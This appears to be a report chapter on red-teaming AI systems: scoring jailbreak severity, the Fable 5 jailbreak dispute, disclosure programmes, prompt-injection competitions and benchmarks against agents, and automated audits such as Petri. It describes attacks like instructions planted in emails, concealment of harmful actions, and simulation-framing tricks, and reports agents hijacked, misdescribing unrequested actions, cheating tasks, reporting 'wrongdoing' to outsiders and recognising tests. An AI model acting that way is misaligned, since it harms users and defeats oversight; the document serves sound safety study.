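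CVSS gives a score of zero to any flaw that does no damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability, however easy it is to exploit. This makes sense for software but not for jailbreaks. Somebody who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent has not read the company's private data, altered anything or stopped the service from working. Read literally, CVSS would score that jailbreak 0.0, because the people in danger are outside the system. This is an example of Khlaaf's distinction between security and safety.

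Jailbreaks are also less reliable than exploits for most software flaws. An exploit for Log4Shell, for example, generally works on every unprotected copy of an affected version, and a patch removes the flaw. A jailbreak may work on one attempt in five, and a new classifier may block the original wording but miss a variation.

Even for software, CVSS is a poor guide to what to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains that the score leaves out whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and whether attackers can reach the affected machine. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced its CVSS-based repair rules for federal agencies with a decision procedure that considers more of the circumstances. Another system, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw within 30 days. An EPSS for jailbreaks would require records of past misuse, which developers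 mostly keep private.

Resilient Cyber expects any jailbreak score to have the same problem as CVSS scores, because severity depends on where the technique is used. The same technique might make one company's customer-service chatbot say something embarrassing but let an attacker shut down another company's servers through an agent that controls them. Organisations would have to adjust the score for their own systems, and most never made the equivalent adjustments for CVSS.

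### Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June imposed export controls on both models, which barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

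The dispute was about how much the jailbreak helped an attacker. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that it gave almost no help. The company found that many weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work.

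That conclusion depends on Anthropic's "safety margin". The company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A jailbreak that gets past the classifiers may therefore reach only material that the company would have been willing to release. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. It is most concerned about universal jailbreaks, and wrote on 30 June that nobody had found one for Fable 5.

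Anthropic's comparison is good evidence about the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about the technique, because a method that gets a model to find easy flaws might also get it to find hard ones. A more informative test would apply the technique to vulnerabilities that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to that model, but the only comparison it describes used Amazon's examples.

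The demonstration code fits awkwardly into Anthropic's own categories. When Anthropic later published a detailed list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block, it classed finding vulnerabilities that other models can find as "low-risk dual use" and developing exploits as "high-risk dual use", with no exception for easy exploits. The demonstration was therefore a high-risk kind of activity, even though what it added to an attacker's existing tools was trivial.

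In a separate case, people also disagreed about whether Fable 5's safeguards had failed. An online jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" the model and posted screenshots of answers on hacking, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of its safeguards, but Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) described the restriction on cyberattacks as bypassed. A screenshot can't settle this because it shows that a model answered, but not whether the safeguards were supposed to stop that answer.

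Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Resilient Cyber writes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, verified that figure. Anthropic says only that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic considered the weakness minor, but the new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

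A second case followed nine days later, when a UK agency was reported to have found universal jailbreaks that got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to help with dangerous hacking. Kahn (2026) writes in *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks'* that they appeared at least as severe as the jailbreak that led to the controls on Fable 5. The significance of that comparison depends on who was right about the Fable 5 jailbreak in June. If the government was, OpenAI's model had a weakness serious enough to justify an emergency order. But if Anthropic was right, "at least as severe" is a very low standard, although a universal jailbreak would easily exceed it.

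### Anthropic's draft scale

According to Resilient Cyber, NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. But a prompt that gets through may be harmless or hard to find, so developers need a way to judge which jailbreaks matter.

After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (none, or "informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A scorer rates the jailbreak on four axes.

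| Axis | Question | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Results that scanners or weaker models can match | Expert-level work, or a large saving of time for experts |
| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does the technique work? | One vulnerability only | Many different tasks |
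| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the known technique into a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it secret | A technique that is already public |

Capability gain depends on how much the output would help somebody who already knows how to hack, while ease of weaponization depends on how skilled somebody has to be at prompting language models. A jailbreak might require an expert prompter without giving that person any new capability.

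The quality of the output also affects capability gain. Suppose a jailbroken model lists 200 possible vulnerabilities and only three are real. An attacker who needs an expert to pick out those three has gained much less than the length of the list suggests.

The scorer begins with capability gain. If it is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Otherwise the scorer adds up the scores on the four axes and uses a table to convert the total into a level. Anthropic can't lower that level but can raise it, for instance because the jailbreak has produced a serious new vulnerability in widely used software, because a fix is unlikely soon, or because the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another one.

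The floor makes it harder for a company to downplay a bad result at the end of the process, but it offers no protection at the start. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score zero or close to it for capability gain. If it scored exactly zero, the number of vulnerabilities it worked on and how easy it was to use would not count. This makes capability gain the most important judgement on the scale, and Anthropic and the US government appear to have disagreed about it.

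### One flaw, two dates

Anthropic uses the Log4Shell flaw to explain why capability gain depends on the date. If a jailbreak had gotten a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool or model could, the capability gain would have been high. The attacker would have had a way into a huge number of computers that defenders did not yet know they had to protect.

If a jailbreak gets a present-day model to find the same flaw, the capability gain is zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell and anyone can read about it. The scoring therefore stops at CJS-0. The model has done the same thing in both cases, but other available tools have improved.

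Log4Shell still has a CVSS base score of 10.0 because the score describes the flaw itself, and an unpatched server is as easy to take over now as it was in 2021. CJS instead describes what a jailbreak contributes. The CVSS score matters to a hospital with an unpatched server, while the CJS level is more useful to an AI company deciding whether to wake its engineers at night.

Measuring a jailbreak against existing tools can understate its seriousness when several companies release similar models. Suppose five equally capable models come out in the same month, each with an equally bad jailbreak. Each company can truthfully report that its jailbreak adds nothing to what an attacker could get from the other four, so all five score zero, even though attackers can do much more than they could a month earlier. If the models come out one at a time, only the first jailbreak scores highly, because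 it becomes part of the baseline for the rest. Scorers could avoid this by comparing each jailbreak with the tools that existed before any of the models came out, but they would have to agree on a cutoff date.

A good argument on the other side is that blocking what attackers can get elsewhere mostly inconveniences defenders. Anthropic gives this reason for letting Fable 5 find vulnerabilities that other widely available models can find, since defenders can then repair them. The argument is persuasive for finding flaws, but less so for writing attack code, which helps defenders less.

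### Can the axes be added?

Adding scores for such different things makes mathematical sense if each score is a kind of logarithm, because adding logarithms multiplies the quantities they represent. Suppose every extra point on any axis makes a jailbreak three times as dangerous. A jailbreak that scores 2, 1, 1 and 0 has a total of 4, and is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 times as dangerous as one that scores 0 on every axis. Multiplying is reasonable because a technique that works on twice as many targets and is available to twice as many attackers could do about four times the damage. Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit", which suggests something like this, though it doesn't claim that each point has a fixed value.

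This also explains why zero capability gain needs a separate rule. If an attacker gains nothing, the danger should be zero, but a score of zero on a logarithmic scale only multiplies the danger by one. No number of points can represent zero danger, so the scorer has to stop. CVSS has a similar rule for flaws with no impact.

A discoverability score of zero does not end the scoring, even though, by the same logic, a jailbreak that no attacker could ever obtain would pose no danger. Continuing to score it seems right, since a secret technique can leak or someone else may soon find it. Discoverability is the axis most likely to change suddenly, so a CJS level should be dated.

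Very different jailbreaks can still get the same total. Suppose one scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other axes, because it helps an expert break into one particular program, takes great skill to use and is known only to the person who reported it. Another scores 1 on every axis, because it saves a hacker a little time on a few routine tasks. Both total 4. If the first affects software that runs a power grid, Anthropic can use its discretion to raise the level. If the second turns out to be only a nuisance, the floor prevents Anthropic from lowering its level. The design allows some scores to be too high so that fewer are too low.

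A developer with many reports therefore needs the four separate scores as well as the severity level. A technique that gives a large capability gain but that few people could find calls for a careful repair, whereas one already spreading on a forum calls for a quick fix, even if the fix is crude and temporarily blocks some harmless requests.

### Who does the scoring

The draft came from Anthropic and its partners, several of which build AI models. Resilient Cyber warns that a scale owned by the companies it is used to judge will face the same doubts as a software maker's scores for its own flaws. It would prefer the scale to belong to a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks. OWASP is also developing AIVSS, a broader score for AI vulnerabilities. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of AIVSS, as are people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft,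 so OWASP ownership would reduce the companies' influence but not remove it.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system for jailbreaks, modelled on CVSS. According to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the system grades capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These are close to three of the four axes in Anthropic's draft. The main advance may be the proposal's backers, because the Forum's members include OpenAI, which Anthropic did not name as a partner. If the members adopt the framework, a jailbreak that works on both Claude and ChatGPT could get one score instead of two incompatible ones. But the Forum is an industry group, so its framework does not answer the objection about independence.

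Companies that use the same list of axes can still disagree about the scores. Two companies could both measure capability gain but compare a jailbreak with different tools, or assume a different level of attacker skill. To measure that disagreement, they would need to score the same past jailbreaks separately and publish how much their scores differed, much as researchers check automated judges against human judges.

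### Reporting a jailbreak

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to reports of jailbreaks but "contest severity", decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, so he has far better access than most outside researchers. Rich Barton-Cooper, who manages research at the training programme MATS, received only an automated reply when he emailed xAI (now part of SpaceX) about a universal jailbreak in October 2025. His email included partly blacked-out evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon.

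Barton-Cooper and Gleave think companies have an incentive to play findings down, because they like to advertise how well their models resist attack. Legal risk may add to this incentive, since a written record that a company knew of a danger could later help someone sue it. Neither incentive proves that a particular rating was too low, and jailbreakers who want a bounty or an audience have an incentive to make their findings sound catastrophic. Outsiders can't check either side's account if the scoring rules are secret.

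According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but grade them against rules that researchers can't see. To submit a finding, a researcher must be accepted into the company's programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. A researcher who finds that the same technique works on another company's model may not be free to warn that company.

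Developers have a good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret until it is fixed, since publishing it earlier could help an attacker, but this doesn't justify permanent secrecy. Google excludes jailbreaks from its programme for reporting security flaws, arguing that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies instead on the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic repaired the Amazon technique in two weeks, which suggests that a narrow fix can be quick, but the extra refusals that came with the repair lend Google's argument some support. The feedback buttons are a poor substitute for a reporting programme because users can flag a bad reply but have nowhere to describe the method that produced it.

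The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement that the Forum's member companies signed in March 2025 to exchange details of threats and vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks. The public can't see how much they use the agreement.

Anthropic has the most open programme for reporting hacking jailbreaks. Anyone can submit a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the lack of a non-disclosure agreement and the freedom to warn other affected companies. Researchers may also publish their findings once they agree the timing with Anthropic, but the programme pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to the pressure on Anthropic after the export controls, since the company's programme for jailbreaks involving weapons of mass destruction is still closed.

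Anthropic has also promised to have a team watch its main reporting channels around the clock, and to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class. Few people would dispute the severity of its example, a jailbreak that somebody is already using to devastate power grids or banks. The promise gives no deadline for the more common case in which a researcher rates a jailbreak's severity as high and Anthropic rates it as low. Anthropic also still decides whether a jailbreak belongs in the most severe class.

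Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their scoring rules and let an independent expert hear appeals. Company leaders could overrule the expert, but published statistics would include these decisions. Eventually, the two want an outside clearing house to do the grading. It would be modelled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. The clearing house would inform every affected company at once, allow a limited time for repairs and then let the researcher publish. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, though companies can still decline to take part.

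## What is different about red teaming AI agents?

A jailbroken chatbot gives an attacker text, which the attacker still has to put to use. An agent can take the harmful step itself, for example by deleting a file or paying a false invoice. A tester therefore has to check what the agent did as well as what it wrote, because an agent can send a private document to a stranger and still give its user a good summary of the morning's meetings.

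### Giving the agent something to do

An agent can only misuse tools it has access to, so the tester first has to build a test environment with tools in it. This means creating a fake inbox or bank account, connecting the tools that act on it, and setting the agent's permissions. The permissions determine which failures are possible. For example, an agent that can read email but has no way to send anything can't leak a document.

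*AgentDojo*, the test on which Nasr and colleagues broke a series of defences, has four simulated environments: an office workspace, a travel-booking system, a Slack messaging account and a bank. In one travel task, a user asks the agent to check the reviews of a Paris hotel and book a room if the rating is above 4. Each exercise pairs an ordinary task like this with one that an attacker wants done, such as sending somebody a link.

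When testing an agent, the tester can define a successful attack as a specific action, such as sending a link, and a program can search the record of the agent's tool use for that action. This is usually more reliable than asking a judge model whether a reply is harmful. But the program checks only for the action the tester specified, so an agent that ignored the attacker but deleted the wrong folder by mistake would pass.

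### An instruction in an email

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's email. One message, from a bakery, ends with a sentence telling any AI assistant that reads it to add "buy a cake" to the user's to-do list. If the assistant adds the item, the bakery's prompt injection has succeeded.

The trick works because a language model receives everything as text. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains that agents generally combine the developer's instructions and the material for the task in a single input, without clearly separating them. The model has to work out from context that the user's request is an instruction and the bakery's sentence is just part of an email, and an attacker tries to make that harder.

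In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants something the developer is trying to withhold, whereas in a prompt injection the user is the victim. The user has asked for something ordinary, and the attacker may be a stranger with no account for the developer to ban. Refusal training also helps less against prompt injection, because an action such as adding an item to a list or forwarding a message is harmless when the user wants it done, and is wrong only because the attacker asked for it instead.

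In a prompt injection attack, the attacker's goal can be almost anything, even getting the agent to reply in a different language. Beutel and colleagues note that this made prompt injection difficult for earlier automated attackers, because no single judge could grade every goal. The attacker also doesn't have to pick a victim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 points out that one email sent to a thousand inboxes compromises every agent that summarises it and follows the instructions in it.

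### The first US government tests

In January 2025, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, published its tests of agent hijacking, which is its name for prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions. Its staff spent several days improving AgentDojo, which included fixing bugs in the scenarios and adding more serious attacks, such as getting the agent to run a program from an unknown website.

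The agents ran on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the best models at resisting AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from the US and UK institutes then developed new attacks for this model on some of the office tasks and tested them on office tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the agent's environment.

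CAISI also looked at five injection tasks separately. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, rising to 80% when the testers made 25 attempts at each. If every attack had an independent 57% chance on each try, at least one of 25 tries would almost certainly have succeeded, so some attacks must have failed almost every time. In the average, sending a harmless email to a stranger also counted the same as running a malicious script, which was dangerous and often succeeded.

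### The Gray Swan competitions

Two months later, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute opened a month-long public competition with $171,800 in prizes, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025). Across 44 scenarios, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built from 22 models to break their rules. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, including repeated successes against every model.

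Competitors could use two routes. In a direct attack they talked to the agent themselves, for instance to get it to open another patient's medical records. In an indirect attack they planted instructions in something the agent would read. (Zou and colleagues call both prompt injection, though the direct route is closer to a jailbreak.)

| What the agent did wrong | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
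|---|---|---|
| Leaked confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Adopted a goal that conflicted with its rules | 7.0% | Not reported |
| Produced prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Took a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

The gap is largest for prohibited actions, the failures that only an agent can have. The comparison isn't controlled, since competitors chose where to spend their effort. The percentages are also based on sessions rather than attempts. About one session in eight ended in a success, compared with about one attempt in 29.

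Larger models were not reliably better at resisting attacks. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and performed better on ability tests, but it was not correspondingly harder to attack. o3-mini and o4-mini had similar ability but differed substantially in how well they resisted attacks. Reasoning for longer helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet a little and o3-mini hardly at all.

Gray Swan's next large competition, in late 2025, also required attacks to stay hidden. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, 8,648 of which succeeded. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and the attacker has planted an instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, a program checked for the harmful action, and a judge model checked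 that the agent's final reply did not reveal the attack.

Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply met the standard for concealing it. Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, but in about three-quarters of those cases its reply did not meet that standard. The 0.5% figure is better if the user would read the reply in time to undo the damage, and the 2% figure is better if not.

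The attackers had advantages a criminal would usually lack. They could see the whole conversation before the agent read their text, and they knew exactly which action they needed to trigger. But they got only one turn and could not respond to what the agent did. The organisers treat the results as an upper limit on how vulnerable the agents are to single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

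They also reran some of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A tester with a small budget might therefore do best to collect attacks on the most resistant model available. One family of near-identical attacks, which told the agent it was inside a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such attacks may exploit common weaknesses in how models follow instructions.

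Gray Swan ran five more rounds of the contest between January and August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection. In October it relaunched its contest platform with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week bounty for attacks on production agents, the software that customers use. The bounty should better show how well finished products resist attacks, because a product may have protections that a simulated inbox leaves out.

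### How models did in 2026

Gray Swan turns the best competition attacks into a benchmark, and Anthropic published results from it in September 2026. The version Anthropic used has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of success against Claude Fable 5.1 with one attempt and a 1.0% chance with 15. The figures for Claude Opus 5 were 0.4% and 4.8%. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest success rate for attackers, 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others fell between 24% and 53%.

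Anthropic had a reason to welcome these results, but Gray Swan ran the test, and the gap is too large for small differences in method to explain. Anthropic's classifiers routed about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. But this seems to have made little difference, since attacks succeeded at about the same low rate whichever model answered.

Scores also change when the benchmark changes. Opus 5's score after 15 attempts was 2.0% when the model came out, according to The Decoder. By September it was 4.8%, but Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report, so the increase is not evidence that the model got worse. By December, Gray Swan was publishing results for version 2.0 of the benchmark.

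An agent's vulnerability depends at least as much on the kind of work it does as on the model. Attacks on Fable 5.1 almost never succeeded when it was coding or calling tools, but when it controlled a computer through the screen, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 4.1% of the time. The gap was larger for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment, but when the agent controlled a screen, single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time and attackers allowed 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Safeguards reduced the 78.6% only to 57.1%. A company that wants an agent to operate its accounting software therefore can't judge the risk from the coding result.

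Attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios, a very good result that The Decoder suggests may mean prompt injection is solved for browser agents. By the rule of three, though, the result is still compatible with attacks succeeding in about 2% of similar scenarios, and people let browser agents read many web pages unsupervised.

TechRepublic reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) that GPT-5.6 resists direct attacks better than attacks through tools and outside content, the kind that puts an innocent user at risk.

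### Training an attacker against a browser

Developers can also red team their own agents outside competitions. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that the company trained by reinforcement learning against its own browser agent, which can click and type on web pages for a user.

Before committing to an attack, the attacker sends a draft to a simulator. The simulator runs the browser agent on a page or email containing the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses that record to revise the draft, and may repeat this several times. Outsiders can't see the agent's full reasoning, so OpenAI's attacker learns much more from each failure than a criminal would. OpenAI hopes this advantage will let it find weaknesses first.

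In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker put an email in a user's inbox that contained instructions to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply.

Earlier automated attackers mostly got agents to output a particular phrase or take a single wrong step. OpenAI says its attacker could lead an agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, using some strategies that its human red teamers had not found. The company trained a new version of the agent to resist these attacks and released it to all Atlas users. Its announcement includes no attack success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped. OpenAI also wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'"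 and advised people to keep the agent logged out of accounts it didn't need.

Anthropic tests its Chrome extension with an automated attacker too, but a simpler one. Anthropic says it tries and combines injection techniques that already work, so it is a weaker test of attacks nobody has thought of.

OpenAI's GPT-Red followed in July 2026. The Hacker News (2026) lists practice scenarios including fraudulent payment instructions and turning off two-factor authentication, both of which a program can check. OpenAI credits GPT-Red with a sixfold drop in failures on its hardest test of direct injections, compared with its best model from four months earlier.

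Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reports that training on more injections left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large set of attacks may be one attack repeated. Perez and colleagues ran into the same lack of variety with chatbots. The problem is easy to miss if a company reports only how many attacks it found.

### When nobody attacks

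An agent can also misbehave without an attacker. It may cheat on a task, lie about what it did, or take an action its user didn't authorise, as some models did when they broke into real systems during cyber tests in 2026. Testers look for this by giving the agent a task and an opportunity to misbehave, then watching what it does.

In Gray Swan's test of cheating on ordinary tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8%, Gemini 4 Neon 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%. Developers also test the monitoring and containment around their own agents, as OpenAI did before it released Astra.

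Testing agents with handmade scenarios is slow because somebody has to invent a company, write its documents and read the resulting transcripts. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that uses language models for most of this work. A researcher writes a *seed instruction*, a few sentences describing a situation to explore, such as an agent discovering wrongdoing at work. An auditor model plans the scenario, writes messages to the target and makes up the results of any tools the target uses. If the target tries to open a file, the auditor writes the file's contents. The auditor can also rewind the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript for traits such as deception and flattery, so people can read the worst cases first.

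The setup resembles the loop of attacker, target and judge, but the auditor often has no forbidden answer to extract. It may only be testing what the target does when lying would be convenient.

Anthropic used Petri to test 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score for misaligned behaviour, slightly below GPT-5's. The scores are useful for little beyond comparing models on the same scenarios, because a set with more opportunities for misaligned behaviour would raise every model's score.

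The transcripts showed that when some agents found apparent wrongdoing in a fictional company's files, they tried to report it to outsiders. They did so more often when their instructions gave them freedom to act and when the company's leaders were complicit. But some also tried to report plainly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets or pouring clean water into the sea. Anthropic suspects that the models were partly following the pattern of a story in which an employee who finds a secret memo is supposed to expose it. A tester who counted the reports of wrongdoing without reading the transcripts might have concluded that the models had strong principles.

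The version of Petri that Anthropic released in January 2026 had 181 seed instructions, two auditor models and judge models from three companies. This mix makes it harder for one developer's model to bias the results towards other models from the same developer. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best and that newer models mostly behaved better than older ones. Grok 4 stood out for taking unrequested actions and then misdescribing them when the user asked about them.

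By September, the audit was part of the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. The model behaved slightly worse overall than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. It was more willing than Opus 5 to believe unproven claims of authorisation, which matters for an agent that reads email from strangers.

### Models that notice the test

A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in deployment. Sonnet 4.5 often produced text speculating that it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledged that this complicated the comparison in which the model ranked first.

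Some clues that a conversation is a test are easy to remove. A simulated user may not talk like a real customer, or the auditor may contradict what it wrote in an earlier file. Petri 2.0 has a classifier that checks each of the auditor's moves and triggers a rewrite if one seems implausible. Anthropic also added names, places and background to the seed instructions, so that the auditor had less to invent. Together, the changes cut the rate at which Claude models said they were in a test by a median of 47.3%. With that reduction, a model that used to say so in 40 of 100 conversations would now do so in about 21.

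That measure counts only models that write down their suspicion. A model might still notice the test but stop mentioning it, and Anthropic says it has no concrete evidence yet of how much the changes reduce unspoken awareness.

Other clues that an agent is being tested are part of what the tester wants to study. To learn whether an agent would abuse access to private files, the tester has to grant that access, which may itself make the agent suspicious. Hiding the temptation can also make the results misleading. When Anthropic moved the opportunities for misbehaviour later in the conversation and surrounded them with dull material, several models took fewer unrequested actions. After reading the transcripts, its researchers concluded that some models had probably not noticed the opportunities, so the lower score could easily have been mistaken for better behaviour.

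In May 2026 Anthropic handed its AI test tool, Petri, to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that evaluates AI, and version 3.0 of the tool came out at the same time, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (2026). Anthropic describes an add-on called Dish that runs the audit with the model's real instructions and the real software around it, so the auditor has less to make up.

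A study from Anthropic's fellowship programme offers some evidence on how much real materials help. Researchers gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code for audits of *reward hacking*, which means cheating to satisfy the letter of a task. The audits' "realism win rate" rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the targets cheated about as often as before. Perhaps suspicion of being tested had not been reducing the cheating, or perhaps the improved audits were still unconvincing enough for the models to recognise them as tests.

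## Who does the testing, with what access, and who requires it?

Auditing an agent with its real instructions and software, as Anthropic does with Dish, requires access to both, which usually only the developer has. Outsiders test whatever version the developer lends them, or buy the finished product and test that.

### The groups that test

A company's own staff can start earliest. They know what the latest training changed, and they can examine things the company would not show outsiders for legal or commercial reasons. Ahmad and colleagues suggest using them first, to give outside testers an idea of where to look. But they tend to look for harms their employer has already defined. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) repeats that criticism and adds that in-house teams often know too much about a system to test it blind, and that their members are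 too alike.

Outside experts are better at judging whether an answer is right. A virologist can see that a protocol would fail, and a Kenyan lawyer might notice that a chatbot's advice about land in Nairobi describes English law. But these experts often know little about attacking models. Anthropic's biosecurity specialists, for example, had to spend time learning how to do it.

Specialist organisations such as METR and SecureBio test models from several companies, so they can tell when a result is unusual. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of how long the model could work alone, whether it would deceive its overseers, and how well it could plan laboratory work and hack. Few teams have the skills to assess all of these. But these organisations need a developer's permission to test a model before release, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

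Government institutes can draw on secret intelligence about real attackers, and some can afford elaborate tests. For one test, the UK AI Security Institute simulated the IT network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research. Two OpenAI models completed it, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes a plan for the company and the US institute to develop shared datasets and procedures for adversarial testing. But a government can change an institute's budget or instructions at any time.

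Bounty hunters usually have only the access a customer has. They earn money only if they find something, so they may keep looking after a salaried tester would have stopped. Digital Watch's *Microsoft offers $5 million for cloud and AI vulnerabilities* reports that Microsoft paid $1.6 million in one edition of its Zero Day Quest contest and offered up to $5 million in the next, with a 50% bonus for high-severity flaws. Bounties direct effort towards flaws that the company already considers serious. A hunter who finds nothing has little reason to report it, so the company can't tell how many people tried.

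Members of the public know how they use a product and which answers would mislead them, in languages and places that a company's staff may never have considered. Most have no special skill at breaking models and little time to learn.

### Four levels of access

A tester's findings also depend on which version of the system they can access. Ahmad and colleagues describe four levels of access, each with strengths and weaknesses.

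| Version | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model without safeguards | Learning about new abilities early enough to influence later training | It is hard to use, may not show the model's full ability, and may take extra work to provide |
| Unreleased model with some safeguards | Testing refusals, and abilities that later training has added | It does not show how safe the final product will be |
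| Unreleased model with safeguards on both the model and the system around it | Testing filters as well as refusals | It may lack account bans and other ways of responding to abuse |
| Released product | Testing everything together, including tools and enforcement | The public already has it |

Suppose testers get the same forbidden protocol out of all four versions of the chatbot that explains laboratory protocols. The first result shows only that the model knows the protocol, because that version has no safeguards. The second shows that refusal training failed, but a filter might still stop the answer in the final product. The third shows that the filters failed too, though the company might have banned a real attacker after a few attempts. Only the fourth shows that a customer could have got the protocol. Someone who reads the transcript without knowing which version was tested could draw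 any of these conclusions.

The earliest findings help most with changing a model, but they are the least useful for describing what customers will get, so testing at one stage can't replace testing at another.

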